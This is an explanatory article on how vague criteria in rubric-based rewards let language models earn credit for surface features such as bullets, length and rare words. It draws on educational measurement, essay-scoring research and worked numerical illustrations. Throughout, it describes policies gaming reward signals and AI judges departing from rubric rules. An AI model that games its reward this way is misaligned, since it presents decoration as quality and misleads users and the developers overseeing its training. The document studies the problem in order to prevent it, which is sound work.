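# Vague rubric criteria as a source of construct-irrelevant reward in model training

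## What is a rubric reward, and when is part of it construct-irrelevant?

A rubric reward is a score that a language model receives during training for meeting written criteria, such as "accurate", "helpful" or "well organised". A rubric is a set of these criteria with weights or score levels. A person or another language model scores each response against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more common. Developers use rubric rewards when a program can't check an answer as it could check a sum, which is the case for medical advice, essays, explanations and most ordinary conversation.

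In a hypothetical example, a rubric includes the criterion "well organised", intended to reward answers that a reader can follow from one point to the next. The model being trained, called the policy, starts opening answers with a bulleted summary, and the grader gives it credit because bullets look organised. Several thousand training steps later, the policy opens with a bulleted summary even when a user wants only the capital of Peru, and its longer explanations are as hard to follow as before. The reward has risen without any improvement in the quality it was meant to measure. Educational testing has terms for this gap between score and quality, and most of them apply to models with little adjustment.

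### Two routes from criteria to reward

In the older method, human raters read two responses to the same prompt, consult their guidelines and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices. It usually assigns each response a number r, and the predicted probability that raters prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Training adjusts r until the predictions fit the choices, and the policy is then trained to produce responses with higher r. Because r is a single number, it doesn't give a separate score for each criterion. If raters favoured bulleted answers when judging organisation, r combines that preference with everything else that influenced their choices. One reason Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give in *Rubrics as Rewards* for seeking an alternative is that preference-based reward models tend to overfit response length, formatting quirks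 and annotators' biases.

Their alternative keeps the criteria apart. An AI judge, meaning a language model that scores responses against a rubric, marks every criterion as met or unmet, and a weighted average turns the marks into a reward:

R = Σ(w_k · s_k) / Σ(w_k)

Here s_k is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if it does not, and w_k is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long rubrics and prompts with short ones. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues a strong language model, working from a reference answer, wrote a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers set the corresponding weights by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. (A pitfall is a likely error, phrased so that avoiding it earns the credit.)

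A rubric for a medical question might require the response to name the right diagnosis (weight 1.0), explain which symptoms point to it (0.7), be well organised (0.3) and avoid recommending a harmful drug (0.9). The reward is the total weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the sum of all the weights, 2.9. A response that names the right diagnosis and avoids the harmful drug, but explains nothing and is badly organised, earns 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. If the same response has a bulleted summary added and the judge then marks it as well organised, the reward rises to 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. The answer is no easier to follow, so the extra 0.10 is construct-irrelevant reward, meaning reward that a response earns through features outside the quality the score should measure.

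A loose criterion is often harmful even when it carries only a tenth of the reward. Gunjal and colleagues trained with GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt (they used 16) and reinforces each one according to how its reward compares with the group's average. In its standard form, GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose all 16 responses earn 0.66 for content and eight of them add the summary. The average is then about 0.71, with eight responses 0.05 above it and eight 0.05 below. Dividing by the spread turns those gaps into +1 and −1. The result would be the same if the only difference were that eight responses found the diagnosis and eight missed it. A small weight therefore limits a loose criterion's effect on the policy only when the sampled responses also differ on a criterion with more weight.

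In these experiments, the strongest variant replaced the formula with one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the judge gave after seeing all the criteria together. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weighted sums easier to interpret but harder to tune, and sometimes brittle. With an overall rating, however, nobody can trace the extra 0.10 to the line of the rubric that produced it.

### The construct and the two threats to it

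In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick summarised the theory he had set out at length in 1989. Its central term is the construct, the quality that a score should measure, such as knowledge of mathematics or impulse control. A score is only one indicator of the construct among others. Messick mostly had people in mind, but his definition of "score" also covers measures of objects, such as the "quality of artistic products". A judge's tick beside the rubric criterion "well organised" is a score under this definition.

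An assessment can mismeasure a construct in two ways. In construct underrepresentation, the assessment is too narrow and leaves out something important. In construct-irrelevant variance, it is too broad, so scores differ systematically for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick held that every assessment has some of both, so the useful question is how much of each it has.

He also distinguished two kinds of construct-irrelevant variance. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when a test of subject knowledge requires so much reading that poor readers miss questions whose answers they know. Irrelevant easiness raises them, as when a clue in the format gives the answer away or a pupil already knows the passage in a comprehension test. The bulleted summary is a case of irrelevant easiness. A case of irrelevant difficulty, which is easier to overlook, is an answer in plain, well-ordered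 paragraphs that a judge marks down for lacking visible structure. Training on both errors pushes the model towards bullets and away from paragraphs.

Messick describes construct-irrelevant variance as "excess reliable variance". Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent scorings of the same response agree, while validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading and using the score as intended. A score can be reliable without being very valid. Suppose a score is the sum of three independent parts: c, which comes from the construct; i, which comes from an irrelevant feature that all judges respond to alike; and e, which is random error. If c accounts for 30% of the variance in scores, i for 60% and e for 10%, two judges who score independently will correlate at 0.9, even though less than a third of the variance comes from the construct. Averaging the scores of ten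 judges cuts the error variance to a tenth and raises reliability to about 0.99, but it raises the construct's share only from 30% to 33%. Averaging reduces only the errors that judges don't share, and they may well share a liking for bullet points.

Part of a reward can be called construct-irrelevant only once the construct has been defined. Messick calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious" and gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas. That skill is arguably a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader construct that American mathematics teachers had adopted as a standard. Bulleted summaries raise the same question. If a developer wants answers that busy people can skim, a summary at the top is part of good organisation, and the policy should learn to include one. If the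 developer wants the reasoning to run in a clear order, the summary is decoration. A rubric whose only criterion on the subject is "well organised" doesn't specify which kind of organisation the developer wants.

For Messick, validity therefore belongs to the meaning of scores and the actions people base on them, not to the rubric itself. Whether that meaning holds in a new population or setting remains an empirical question. (He discusses one way to organise the inquiry, Michael Kane's method of listing the assumptions behind an interpretation and checking those most in need of support.) This matters more in model training than in a school because training changes the responses being scored. Before training, the policy's responses that have a summary at the top may also tend to be carefully organised, so a judge who relies on the summary will usually be right about the organisation. Once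 the policy has learned to add a summary to every response, the summary is no longer evidence of careful organisation, and the score's meaning has changed even though the rubric and the judge have not.

### Vagueness and ambiguity

People use "vague" and "ambiguous" almost interchangeably to describe phrases like "well organised". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026), which discusses language models that settle contested terms by silently choosing one reading, distinguishes the two. An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings, as when "harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term has one meaning but no clear boundary. Everybody knows what "tall" means, for example, but there is no particular height at which it starts. A term can be both ambiguous and vague. Even after a reader has taken "harmful" to mean emotional harm, some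 cases will be borderline.

The criterion "well organised" is both ambiguous and vague. It is ambiguous because it may refer to the order of the ideas or to the layout on the page. Even if it refers to the order of the ideas, it is vague because it remains unclear whether an answer with four steps in sequence and one long digression qualifies. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mostly treat ambiguity and vagueness together, because most of the harms they discuss can come from either. When repairing a rubric, it is better to separate them because they need different fixes. One added sentence can settle which sense is meant, but borderline cases will remain, and dealing with them takes a threshold, a set of examples or a decision to accept the vagueness.

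For training, a criterion is vague if its wording leaves many actual responses neither clearly meeting it nor clearly failing it. Having some borderline cases is not a fault, since almost every word has them. "The answer is in French" has a few, but they rarely come up. An unresolved ambiguity can also leave it unclear whether a response meets a criterion, as with a neat-looking answer whose ideas come in no sensible order.

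### Four faults with one symptom

Return to the policy that opens everything with bullets. An observer who sees only the responses and the rising reward cannot tell why it does so, and there are at least four possible reasons:

1. The wording is vague. The criterion is "well organised", and a judge can count a summary as organisation without misreading anything.
2. Criteria are missing. Suppose the rubric contains a perfectly clear requirement for a short summary at the top, which the developer really wants, and no requirement about the explanation that follows. The policy supplies the summary and neglects the rest.
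3. The weights are wrong. The rubric covers the explanation as well, but so cheaply that the policy does better by perfecting its summaries.
4. The judge misapplies a clear criterion. The wording is "the steps appear in the order in which the reader must carry them out", the steps are out of order, and the judge, impressed by the bullets, passes the response anyway.

Each fault has its own repair: rewriting the criterion, adding one, changing a weight, or replacing or retraining the judge. A team that misidentifies the fault can spend a long time rewording criteria when the problem is the weights. People most easily confuse a vague criterion with a misapplied one. A team can tell them apart by asking whether a careful reader could prove the judge wrong from the wording alone. The reader can do this quickly in the example with the steps out of order, but when the criterion is "well organised",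 they can only say that they would have decided otherwise.

In Messick's terms, missing criteria are construct underrepresentation, while vague wording and misapplication are two sources of construct-irrelevant variance. Wrong weights fit neither category well, because a rubric can include every part of the construct and nothing irrelevant, yet still weight the parts wrongly. They violate another of his requirements, that the way a score combines its parts should match the structure of the construct. In the reward formula, a missing criterion is one with a weight of zero, so there is no clear boundary between missing criteria and wrong weights.

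Researchers have only recently begun to examine rubrics apart from the judges who use them. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for conflating the two by rating a rubric on how well judges agreed or how much a model improved. They list nine ways in which a rubric can fail, including subjective language, missing criteria and miscalibrated weights. To test whether these failures can be told apart, they damaged 60 rubrics written by human experts in known ways and computed 17 measures of each rubric before and after. A simple classifier used the changes in those measures to identify which of eight kinds of damage a rubric had, and was right 75.0% of the time. A leading language model that read the damaged rubrics and named the fault directly was right 56.7% of the time, and it recognised an undamaged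 rubric as sound only 18% of the time. The faults therefore change a rubric's text in distinguishable ways, though the classifier had the advantage of comparing each rubric with its undamaged original, which nobody has in practice.

Aich and colleagues' treatment of vague wording is harder to accept. They class subjective language as a reliability problem because it makes scores hard to reproduce. It often does, but if every judge takes bullets as the sign of a "well organised" answer, the scores reproduce perfectly and still reward bullets rather than organisation. Their measure of construct-irrelevant variance, a concept they take from Messick and from a 2004 article by Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing, would not detect this, because it adds up the weight on criteria whose subject is peripheral to the task. A criterion can address a central subject and still be worded so loosely that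 irrelevant features satisfy it, which shows only in the scores.

They report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics had reversed weights, giving more credit for requirements that an expert panel judged less essential. The panel consisted of five personas that GPT-5.5 generated for each task. The figure therefore measures disagreement between a language model and the people who wrote the rubrics about what matters, and the people may have been right.

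Real rubrics can have several of these faults at once. Gunjal and colleagues tested a version of their method that applied one fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", to every prompt. It did worse than the versions with a rubric for each prompt, which they attributed to the requirements and common errors that a generic list misses. That explanation is plausible, but the fixed list also weighted all its criteria equally, and "concise" is as vague as "well organised", so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the loss came from each fault.

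## What did essay scoring find out about vague criteria?

Essay examiners used vague criteria long before anyone trained a language model on scores. "Good writing" is at least as vague as "well organised", and a mark for it can decide who gets into a school or university. By the 1930s, researchers were giving the same essays to several examiners and comparing the marks.

### Fifty-three readers and no criteria

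In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) studied why judges of student writing disagree. They worked at Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American organisation that develops admissions tests. They had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability on a nine-point scale. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers gave them no common criteria because they wanted to see the differences of opinion in "uncontrolled grading".

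Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven different grades out of a possible nine, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers' grades was .31, so one reader's grades typically accounted for about a tenth of the variance in another's. Readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another.

Diederich and his colleagues used factor analysis to find a pattern in the disagreement. They correlated each reader's grades with every other reader's, then looked for a few underlying dimensions that would reproduce those correlations. Readers whose grades rose and fell together ended up on the same dimension. Five of these groups, or "schools of thought", emerged. Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, list the researchers' names for them: ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording.

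More than half of the variability in grades was random or came from preferences peculiar to one reader, and the five schools explain only part of the rest. The readers also shared a core of agreement on general merit. Haswell and Elliot point to a table in the appendix which suggests that a single general factor lay behind all five schools. An earlier ETS study with 20 readers and 38 essays, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950), had a similar result. Torgerson and Green found one large general factor, along with three weak group factors that they thought might be due to chance.

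The disagreement between the schools looks more like ambiguity than vagueness. One reader took "good" to mean good ideas and another thought it meant clean mechanics. But a reader who cared little about spelling may have thought it irrelevant, or relevant but minor, and the grade alone doesn't show which. The study therefore measures what happens when an examiner specifies neither criteria nor weights, and its results can't show how much harm one imprecise word does in an otherwise careful rubric.

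One remedy was to average several readers' marks. If the typical correlation r between two readers is .31, the standard formula for pooling k readers, k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r), gives a correlation of about .82 between the averages of two separate panels of ten. British examiners were already averaging marks. Haswell and Elliot recount that from 1940 the county of Devon had four teachers read each entrance essay quickly and averaged their marks. The average is much steadier than a single mark, but averaging does not remove a preference for long essays that all four teachers share.

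Diederich's remedy, published in 1966, was a scale of eight weighted criteria, among them "ideas", "organization" and "flavor". Later scholars criticised the 1961 study and its descendants for reducing writing to a few categories. Haswell, once among those critics, argues in *Paul B. Diederich?* (2014) that Diederich meant the scale as a common vocabulary in which teachers could resolve their differences, not as a way to put a number on a paper. That defence seems fair, but the scale is weak as a scoring rule because two readers who both give a paper five points for "flavor" may mean different things by the word.

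### What readers put in the gaps

Readers who score several criteria separately tend to let a general impression affect every score, and AI judges do something similar. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this tendency in human raters in a 1920 article, *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. Army officers had rated their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and the ratings correlated more highly and more evenly than the qualities themselves plausibly could. Thorndike concluded that the officers' feeling about each man as a whole had influenced every rating, and he called this a halo.

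Irrelevant features also influence teachers' grades. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which errors of spelling, punctuation and grammar affected trainee teachers' grades although they had been told to grade on content alone. In a later experiment, such errors lowered teachers' marks even on criteria that concerned only content. The instruction to grade on "content alone" is fairly clear, so the trainees were misapplying it. If the criterion had been "development of ideas", nobody could have shown from the wording that they were misapplying it.

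Marks for different traits can correlate without a halo, since people who reason well often spell well. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* (Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe, 1990) reports that several studies even found a higher true correlation between traits than between their ratings. The spelling experiments are better evidence of a halo because the researchers varied the errors independently of the content.

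In *The Validity of Using Holistic Scoring to Evaluate Writing* (1984), Davida Charney criticised holistic scoring, which most large writing tests had adopted by then. Each reader gives the whole essay a single mark, usually after one quick reading, and the final score combines two or more independent marks. Test organisations had raised agreement between readers by training them with scoring guides and sample essays. Charney objected that such agreement doesn't establish that readers are responding to writing ability, and she reviewed evidence that scores track length, handwriting and other features that a reader can take in at a glance. Thompson, in *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality*, conceded that English teachers sort papers consistently by general impression, but wrote that nobody knew "the decisive qualities on which the sorting was based".

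Scoring instructions can also produce artificial agreement. In a 1950 comparison at ETS that Haswell and Elliot describe, Ann Coward told holistic readers to use every category on a ten-point scale and to place most papers near the middle. Readers who scored the parts of the essays separately had no such rule. Haswell and Elliot suspect that the correlations between the two methods were partly due to this rule.

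Researchers have studied length more than any other surface feature. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a review in which most studies found a correlation of .50 to .70 between the length of a response and its score. Their own first study used 2,389 essays that pupils in Germany and Switzerland had written in 30 minutes for an English test. Trained ETS raters had scored the essays from 0 to 5. The rubric's criteria included good organisation, well-developed ideas and accurate English, but not word count. The pupils' English proficiency and background variables such as gender explained 38% of the variance in scores, and adding word count raised this to 62%.

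It is unclear whether the extra 24 points are bias. Proficiency here meant grades, reading, listening and the pupils' confidence in their own writing, which leaves out much of what makes an essay good. An argument needs some length, and in a timed test in a foreign language, fluency may be part of what the examiner wants to measure. Fleckenstein and colleagues therefore had 84 trainee teachers score essays chosen so that length and expert score were unrelated. The trainees preferred the short essays, giving them 3.11 on average against 2.70 for the long ones.

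The experiment doesn't show whether the trainees were biased against length or the experts were biased towards it, because the experts' scores were its only measure of quality. If those scores include a bonus for length, then a long essay with an expert score of 3 is weaker than a short essay with the same score, and the trainees were right to mark it down. Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that novices are less biased than trained raters, and they treat the experts' preference for length as at least partly justified.

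For *Assessment Criteria in a Large-Scale Writing Test* (2002), Tom Lumley asked four experienced raters to think aloud while they scored texts from an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. The scale and its rules didn't cover everything in the texts. Raters tried to stay close to the scale's wording, but their first impression of a text also strongly influenced them, and they had to reconcile the two. Lumley described their methods for doing so as somewhat indeterminate. He still thought that raters could score consistently if they had training and supplementary guidelines. That consistency would then come partly from rules and habits outside the rubric.

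### Software fitted to readers' marks

Developers based essay-scoring software on the marks such readers gave. They collected marked essays and had a program measure features of each one, such as its length, number of errors and rarity of vocabulary. They then weighted these features so that their sum came as close as possible to the human marks. The resulting program rewards any measured feature that went with high marks in the sample, whether or not the readers meant to reward it, and never applies the criterion "well developed" itself.

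Length was the most convenient predictor of human ratings. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a study in which the number of words and its square alone explained 53% of the variance in those ratings. They also cite evidence that statistically fitted versions of e-rater, the ETS scoring program, gave length more weight than human raters did. Rare words are also easy to count. In *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality*, the best predictors of human essay ratings were complex syntax, varied vocabulary and word frequency, and the better-rated essays used more sophisticated language. None of the 26 measures of cohesion, the links that help a reader follow a text, correlated with the ratings.

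In 2014 Les Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built the BABEL Generator, which takes a few keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of rare words. Commercial scoring software gave the essays high marks. The software had learned from essays by people who were trying to say something. In such essays, a large vocabulary and a long text do tend to accompany better content, so the software could score them without checking for meaning separately.

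### A scorer that reads

Language models have removed some of these weaknesses. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a scorer that uses GPT-5-series models to identify features of an answer and a regression to turn them into a score from 1 to 5. The answers came from a test run by their employer, which gives students a situation, such as two friends quarrelling over a group project, and asks what they would do. It measures skills like collaboration, so spelling and style are outside the construct. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 real answers, averaging 54 words, and scored them again. The effect size d below is the change in the mean score divided by the scores' standard deviation.

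| Change to the answers | Mean score | d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence restating the scenario added | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful added | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| 30% of characters wrong | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 40% of characters wrong | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Answer moved to a question about another skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Repeating the answer lowered scores with this scorer, although it had raised them by an average of 0.93 on a six-point scale in an earlier system built on a smaller kind of neural network. Spelling errors made little difference until more than 30% of the characters were wrong, when a human reader struggles to make out the sentence. When Walsh and Ivan had a model rewrite the answers in simpler or more elaborate English, the effects were small, but elaborate English again scored higher, with averages of 2.89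 for the simplest versions and 3.22 for the most elaborate. The simplest versions were also shorter, so they may have lost some content.

These good results may have come from using a modern language model, which can process an answer's meaning, where older software counted its words. They may also have come from scoring particular behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, which left little room to reward anything else. Running the same models with a loose criterion like "shows good interpersonal skills" would have distinguished these explanations, but Walsh and Ivan didn't do this. Their alterations were also mostly crude. The stock sentence, a promise to act in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", was the only addition that resembled what a coached candidate would write, and it raised the score. The sentence has some relevant content, but a candidate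 can add it to any answer without having thought about the situation.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short answers. The models still fell short of human agreement, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected their scores. Many of the models were of the GPT-4 generation or older, so the size of the shortfall is probably out of date. A more lasting finding may be that the difficulty of a question for human scorers didn't predict its difficulty for the models. Some of the questions that people scored most easily were the hardest for the models, so a criterion that is clear to the person who wrote it may not be clear to an AI judge.

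### When the models write the essays

In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature scored six essays by Korean pupils and 24 by four language models, using a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the pupils' averaged 53.44.

Two criteria, correct spelling and usage and a register suited to the genre, accounted for 44.7% of that gap. The models received full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings and for register in 70. The pupils did better on creative content (4.44 against 1.39 out of 10), natural Korean phrasing and creative expression, but the readers hardly agreed on those three criteria. The reliability of a single reader's scores, where 1 means perfect agreement, was .605 for the total score, .185 for creative content and .091 for natural phrasing. One reader found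 every model's Korean more natural than the pupils', and another found the reverse.

The wording partly explains the difference in agreement. The rubric gives 10 points for spelling if errors stay below 1% of the word count, 5 if they stay below 3%, and otherwise none. For creative content, the scale is "10: yes; 0: no". Wording can't be the whole explanation, because register also had just two levels, "appropriate" and "inappropriate", and the readers gave nearly every model essay full marks for it.

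Vagueness did not cause most of the models' lead, however. The spelling criterion is precise, and the readers seem to have applied it as written. If the total misrepresents the quality of the essays, the weights are a more likely cause. The rubric gives 50 of its 100 points to expression, while the national framework it adapts gives 10 of 45. The readers helped write the rubric, and nobody has validated it. Other reasons for caution are that the sample is tiny, the models date from around 2024, and the readers were guessing who had written each essay while they scored it.

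Even so, the scores suggest that if a developer trained a model on this rubric, the spelling and register criteria would make almost no difference within the groups of responses that GRPO compares, because nearly every model essay already gets full marks on them. More of the training signal would come from the criteria on which essays still differ, including creativity, where whether an essay gets a 10 or a 0 depends heavily on the reader.

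### From pupils to policies

Reward models learn their standards from human judgments, much as e-rater did, including preferences that aren't in the guidelines. Charney's objection to trained essay readers applies equally to a panel of AI judges that agree because they share the same preferences.

A pupil meets a given rubric a few times and can ask a teacher what "well developed" means. A policy usually never sees the rubric and learns only from the scores, but it gets far more of them. With 16 responses to each prompt, as in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, a run over just 1,000 prompts produces 16,000 scored attempts. Perelman used a hunch and some programming to discover that scoring software would accept nonsense, and a policy trained against the same software could discover this by trial and error. A policy can also pad its answers more easily than a pupil who has 30 minutes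 to write. Of the 1,308 essays from which Fleckenstein and colleagues drew their experiment, only 15 were both long and poor. Raters who rely on length will therefore seldom misjudge such pupils badly, but a policy can produce any number of long, poor answers.

Exposure also changes which errors matter. One reader's whim may settle a pupil's grade, which is a serious injustice and the reason examiners worried so much about correlations like .31 between readers. In model training, the whims of 53 different readers would largely cancel out over thousands of steps. But the scores often come from a single AI judge, so a quirk that would have affected only one reader's papers affects every response the policy writes.

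## How does a vague criterion turn into credit for surface features?

Bulleted summaries can earn reward without any judge breaking a rule. The argument that leads from loose wording to decorated answers has five steps:

1. The wording of a criterion leaves many responses neither clearly meeting it nor clearly failing it.
2. Raters have to score those responses anyway, and they decide by a cue that is quick to see, such as layout, length or a confident tone.
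3. In the responses that raters have seen so far, the cue usually accompanies the intended quality, so the scores look sound.
4. Raters rely on the same cue, so averaging their scores doesn't remove it.
5. Training makes the cue more common without a matching rise in quality.

This can happen even when raters are careful and the policy isn't trying to deceive anyone. The damage depends largely on how easily the policy can produce the cue.

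### How raters settle borderline cases

A judge who must mark a criterion as met or unmet can't ask for clarification. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss a rubric with terms like "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". These terms mean different things in different political traditions, but a model that applies the rubric has to choose one reading.

In *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick used the term "attribute substitution" for what happens when a person who has to assess one attribute of a thing instead assesses a related attribute that comes to mind more easily, usually without noticing. Kahneman gives an example in his 2002 Nobel Prize lecture. College students were asked how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first,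 but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first, apparently because students used their feelings about dating, which were already in mind, to answer the harder question about happiness.

The lecture also describes how people judge a mountain's distance partly by how blurred it looks. Blur is a good cue in ordinary weather, but in haze it makes mountains seem farther away than they are. People know the day is hazy and could allow for it, but they usually don't. A bulleted summary may similarly be a reliable cue to organisation until a policy starts adding one to every response.

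On Kahneman's account, people correct such judgments when they notice a factor they had left out, or when a decisive rule contradicts their impression. A judge impressed by bullet points can still discover the mistake if the criterion requires steps in the right order, but "well organised" gives the judge nothing definite to check. Vague wording can therefore do harm even if it doesn't create the habit of judging by layout, because it removes the means of catching the mistake.

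Kahneman considers another explanation, that people answer the question as they understand it. Someone estimating a basketball team's chance of winning may reasonably think the question is about how strong the two teams are. He doubts that this explains most of his results, because educated people know that probability and resemblance are different things. His reply is less convincing for rubrics, where a judge may sincerely believe that "well organised" refers to layout. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make the same point about "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on raters' choices.) The reward is the same whether a judge has misunderstood the criterion or replaced it without noticing. The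 fix may differ, because a definition corrects a misunderstanding but won't necessarily stop a judge from using an easier cue.

In a small study, *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three people evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They often conflated criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency, and they relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. The questions and scoring forms also changed between rounds, so density may not have caused the greater reliance on surface cues.

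AI judges also fill gaps in a rubric, as Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. They gave six language models the exact scores of two responses on five criteria and told them to withhold a verdict if each response was better on at least one criterion. Depending on the model, the judges still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. In 577 cases a judge chose the same response after the researchers swapped the two, and it was always the response that won on more criteria, although the instructions had forbidden majority voting.

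This was a misapplied rule, not a vague criterion. The results for judges that reason in writing before they answer are more relevant. Given exact scores and an explicit rule, these judges broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But in 29.8% of 400 conflicts where the rubric did not specify how to weigh one criterion against another, a leading model, GPT-6.1-sol, picked a winner without stating the assumption it had added. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-6.1-sol worked from the text of the responses rather than from ready-made scores. Still, even a judge that reasons well cannot recover a decision that the rubric's author never made.

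### What a small bias does to the scores

The effect of a shared cue is easiest to see in a simple model. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let the score of a response be

S = aQ + bF + e

where Q is the intended quality, such as how easily a reader can follow the answer, F is a surface feature, such as the amount of bulleting, and e is a rater's random error. Q and F are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The numbers a and b are the weights that raters in effect give to quality and to the feature. Let a be 0.8, b be 0.2 and the variance of the error be 0.32.

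The variance of the scores is 0.8² + 0.2² + 0.32 = 0.64 + 0.04 + 0.32 = 1, of which the feature explains 4%. Reliability, here the share of the variance that another rater's scores would reproduce, is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Averaging the scores of eight raters cuts the error variance from 0.32 to 0.04 without changing the other two terms, so the total falls to 0.72. Reliability rises to 0.68/0.72, or 0.94, and the feature's share to 0.04/0.72, or 5.6%. Most people would accept a measure with these figures.

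Checking raters against expert judgments may even favour one who relies on the cue. So far, bullets have been unrelated to quality in the model, but in ordinary responses the two may be correlated. If their correlation is 0.5, a single rater's score correlates with quality at (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5)/√1.16, or 0.84. For an otherwise identical rater who gives bullets no weight, the figure is 0.8/√0.96, or 0.82. A developer who compared these two raters before training would choose the one who relies on bullets.

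That advantage is certain only while responses resemble those in the check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model that was accurate earlier may not stay accurate once training has changed the responses.

### What training does to a small bias

To add training to the illustration, return to uncorrelated Q and F, and let q and f be the amounts by which training raises average quality and the average level of the feature. Each change has a cost that grows with its square, and quality is twenty times as costly to raise. Training maximises

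aq + bf − (20q² + f²)/2

At the maximum, a little more of either would add as much penalty as reward. For quality this means a = 20q, so q = 0.8/20 = 0.04. For the feature it means b = f, so f = 0.2. The reward gained is 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 from quality and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 from the feature. The feature explained 4% of the variance in scores before training, but it supplies 0.04/0.072, or 56%, of the reward gained during training.

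The two percentages differ because the feature is easier to increase than quality. Before training, the feature contributes (0.2/0.8)², or one sixteenth, as much variance as quality. Training multiplies that ratio by twenty, to 1.25. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Rise in quality | Rise in feature | Reward from quality | Reward from feature | Feature's share of gain |
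|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording (a = 0.8, b = 0.2) | 0.040 | 0.20 | 0.032 | 0.040 | 56% |
| Sharper wording (a = 0.85, b = 0.05) | 0.043 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.0025 | 6% |
| Vague wording, feature as costly as quality | 0.040 | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 6% |
| Vague wording, eight raters with eight unrelated cues | 0.040 | 0.025 per cue | 0.032 | 0.005 | 14% |

Sharper wording makes the policy's output slightly better and much less ornate. It also cuts the total gain in reward from 0.072 to 0.039, so a developer who picked the rubric with the larger gain would pick the vague one. The sharper wording helps only if judges follow it, which is an assumption of the model.

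*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses training that maximises reward but penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. Its parameter β grows as that penalty weakens. When β is small, the change in any feature of the responses is about β times the covariance between that feature and the reward, measured across the starting model's responses to the same prompt. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, and it is small if either hardly varies.

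Suppose one model's answers to one prompt vary a lot in bulleting, with a variance of 1, but little in quality, with a variance of 0.05, because the model knows much the same things each time. With β = 1, the formula gives a rise of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 in bulleting and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 in quality, the same values as before. The formula is exact for a reward of this form if both quantities follow a bell curve. Quality therefore rises little when the starting model seldom writes an answer much better than its usual one. The twentyfold difference in variance is an assumption, and the true ratio will vary with the task and the model.

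In the illustration, quality rises slightly however many bullets the policy adds. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) instead assumes that the policy divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities. Formatting takes little effort and factual accuracy takes a lot. Effort put into one is unavailable for the other, so quality can fall while the reward rises. In the experiments in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), policies trained on the sum of two rewards first moved towards responses that served the main goal, then settled on whichever reward was easier to earn, which was never the one for correctness. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose answers gained jargon and citations but became less accurate. However, the model's reward measured surface features directly, so vague wording played no part.

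### Where the argument weakens

The problem is much smaller when raters interpret the vague criterion in different ways. If eight raters each respond to a different, unrelated feature, averaging their scores reduces the effect of each feature along with the raters' errors. Together, the features then explain only 0.7% of the variance in the average score. The policy can still pick up a little of each feature, which is why the last row of the table gives 14% rather than a figure near zero.

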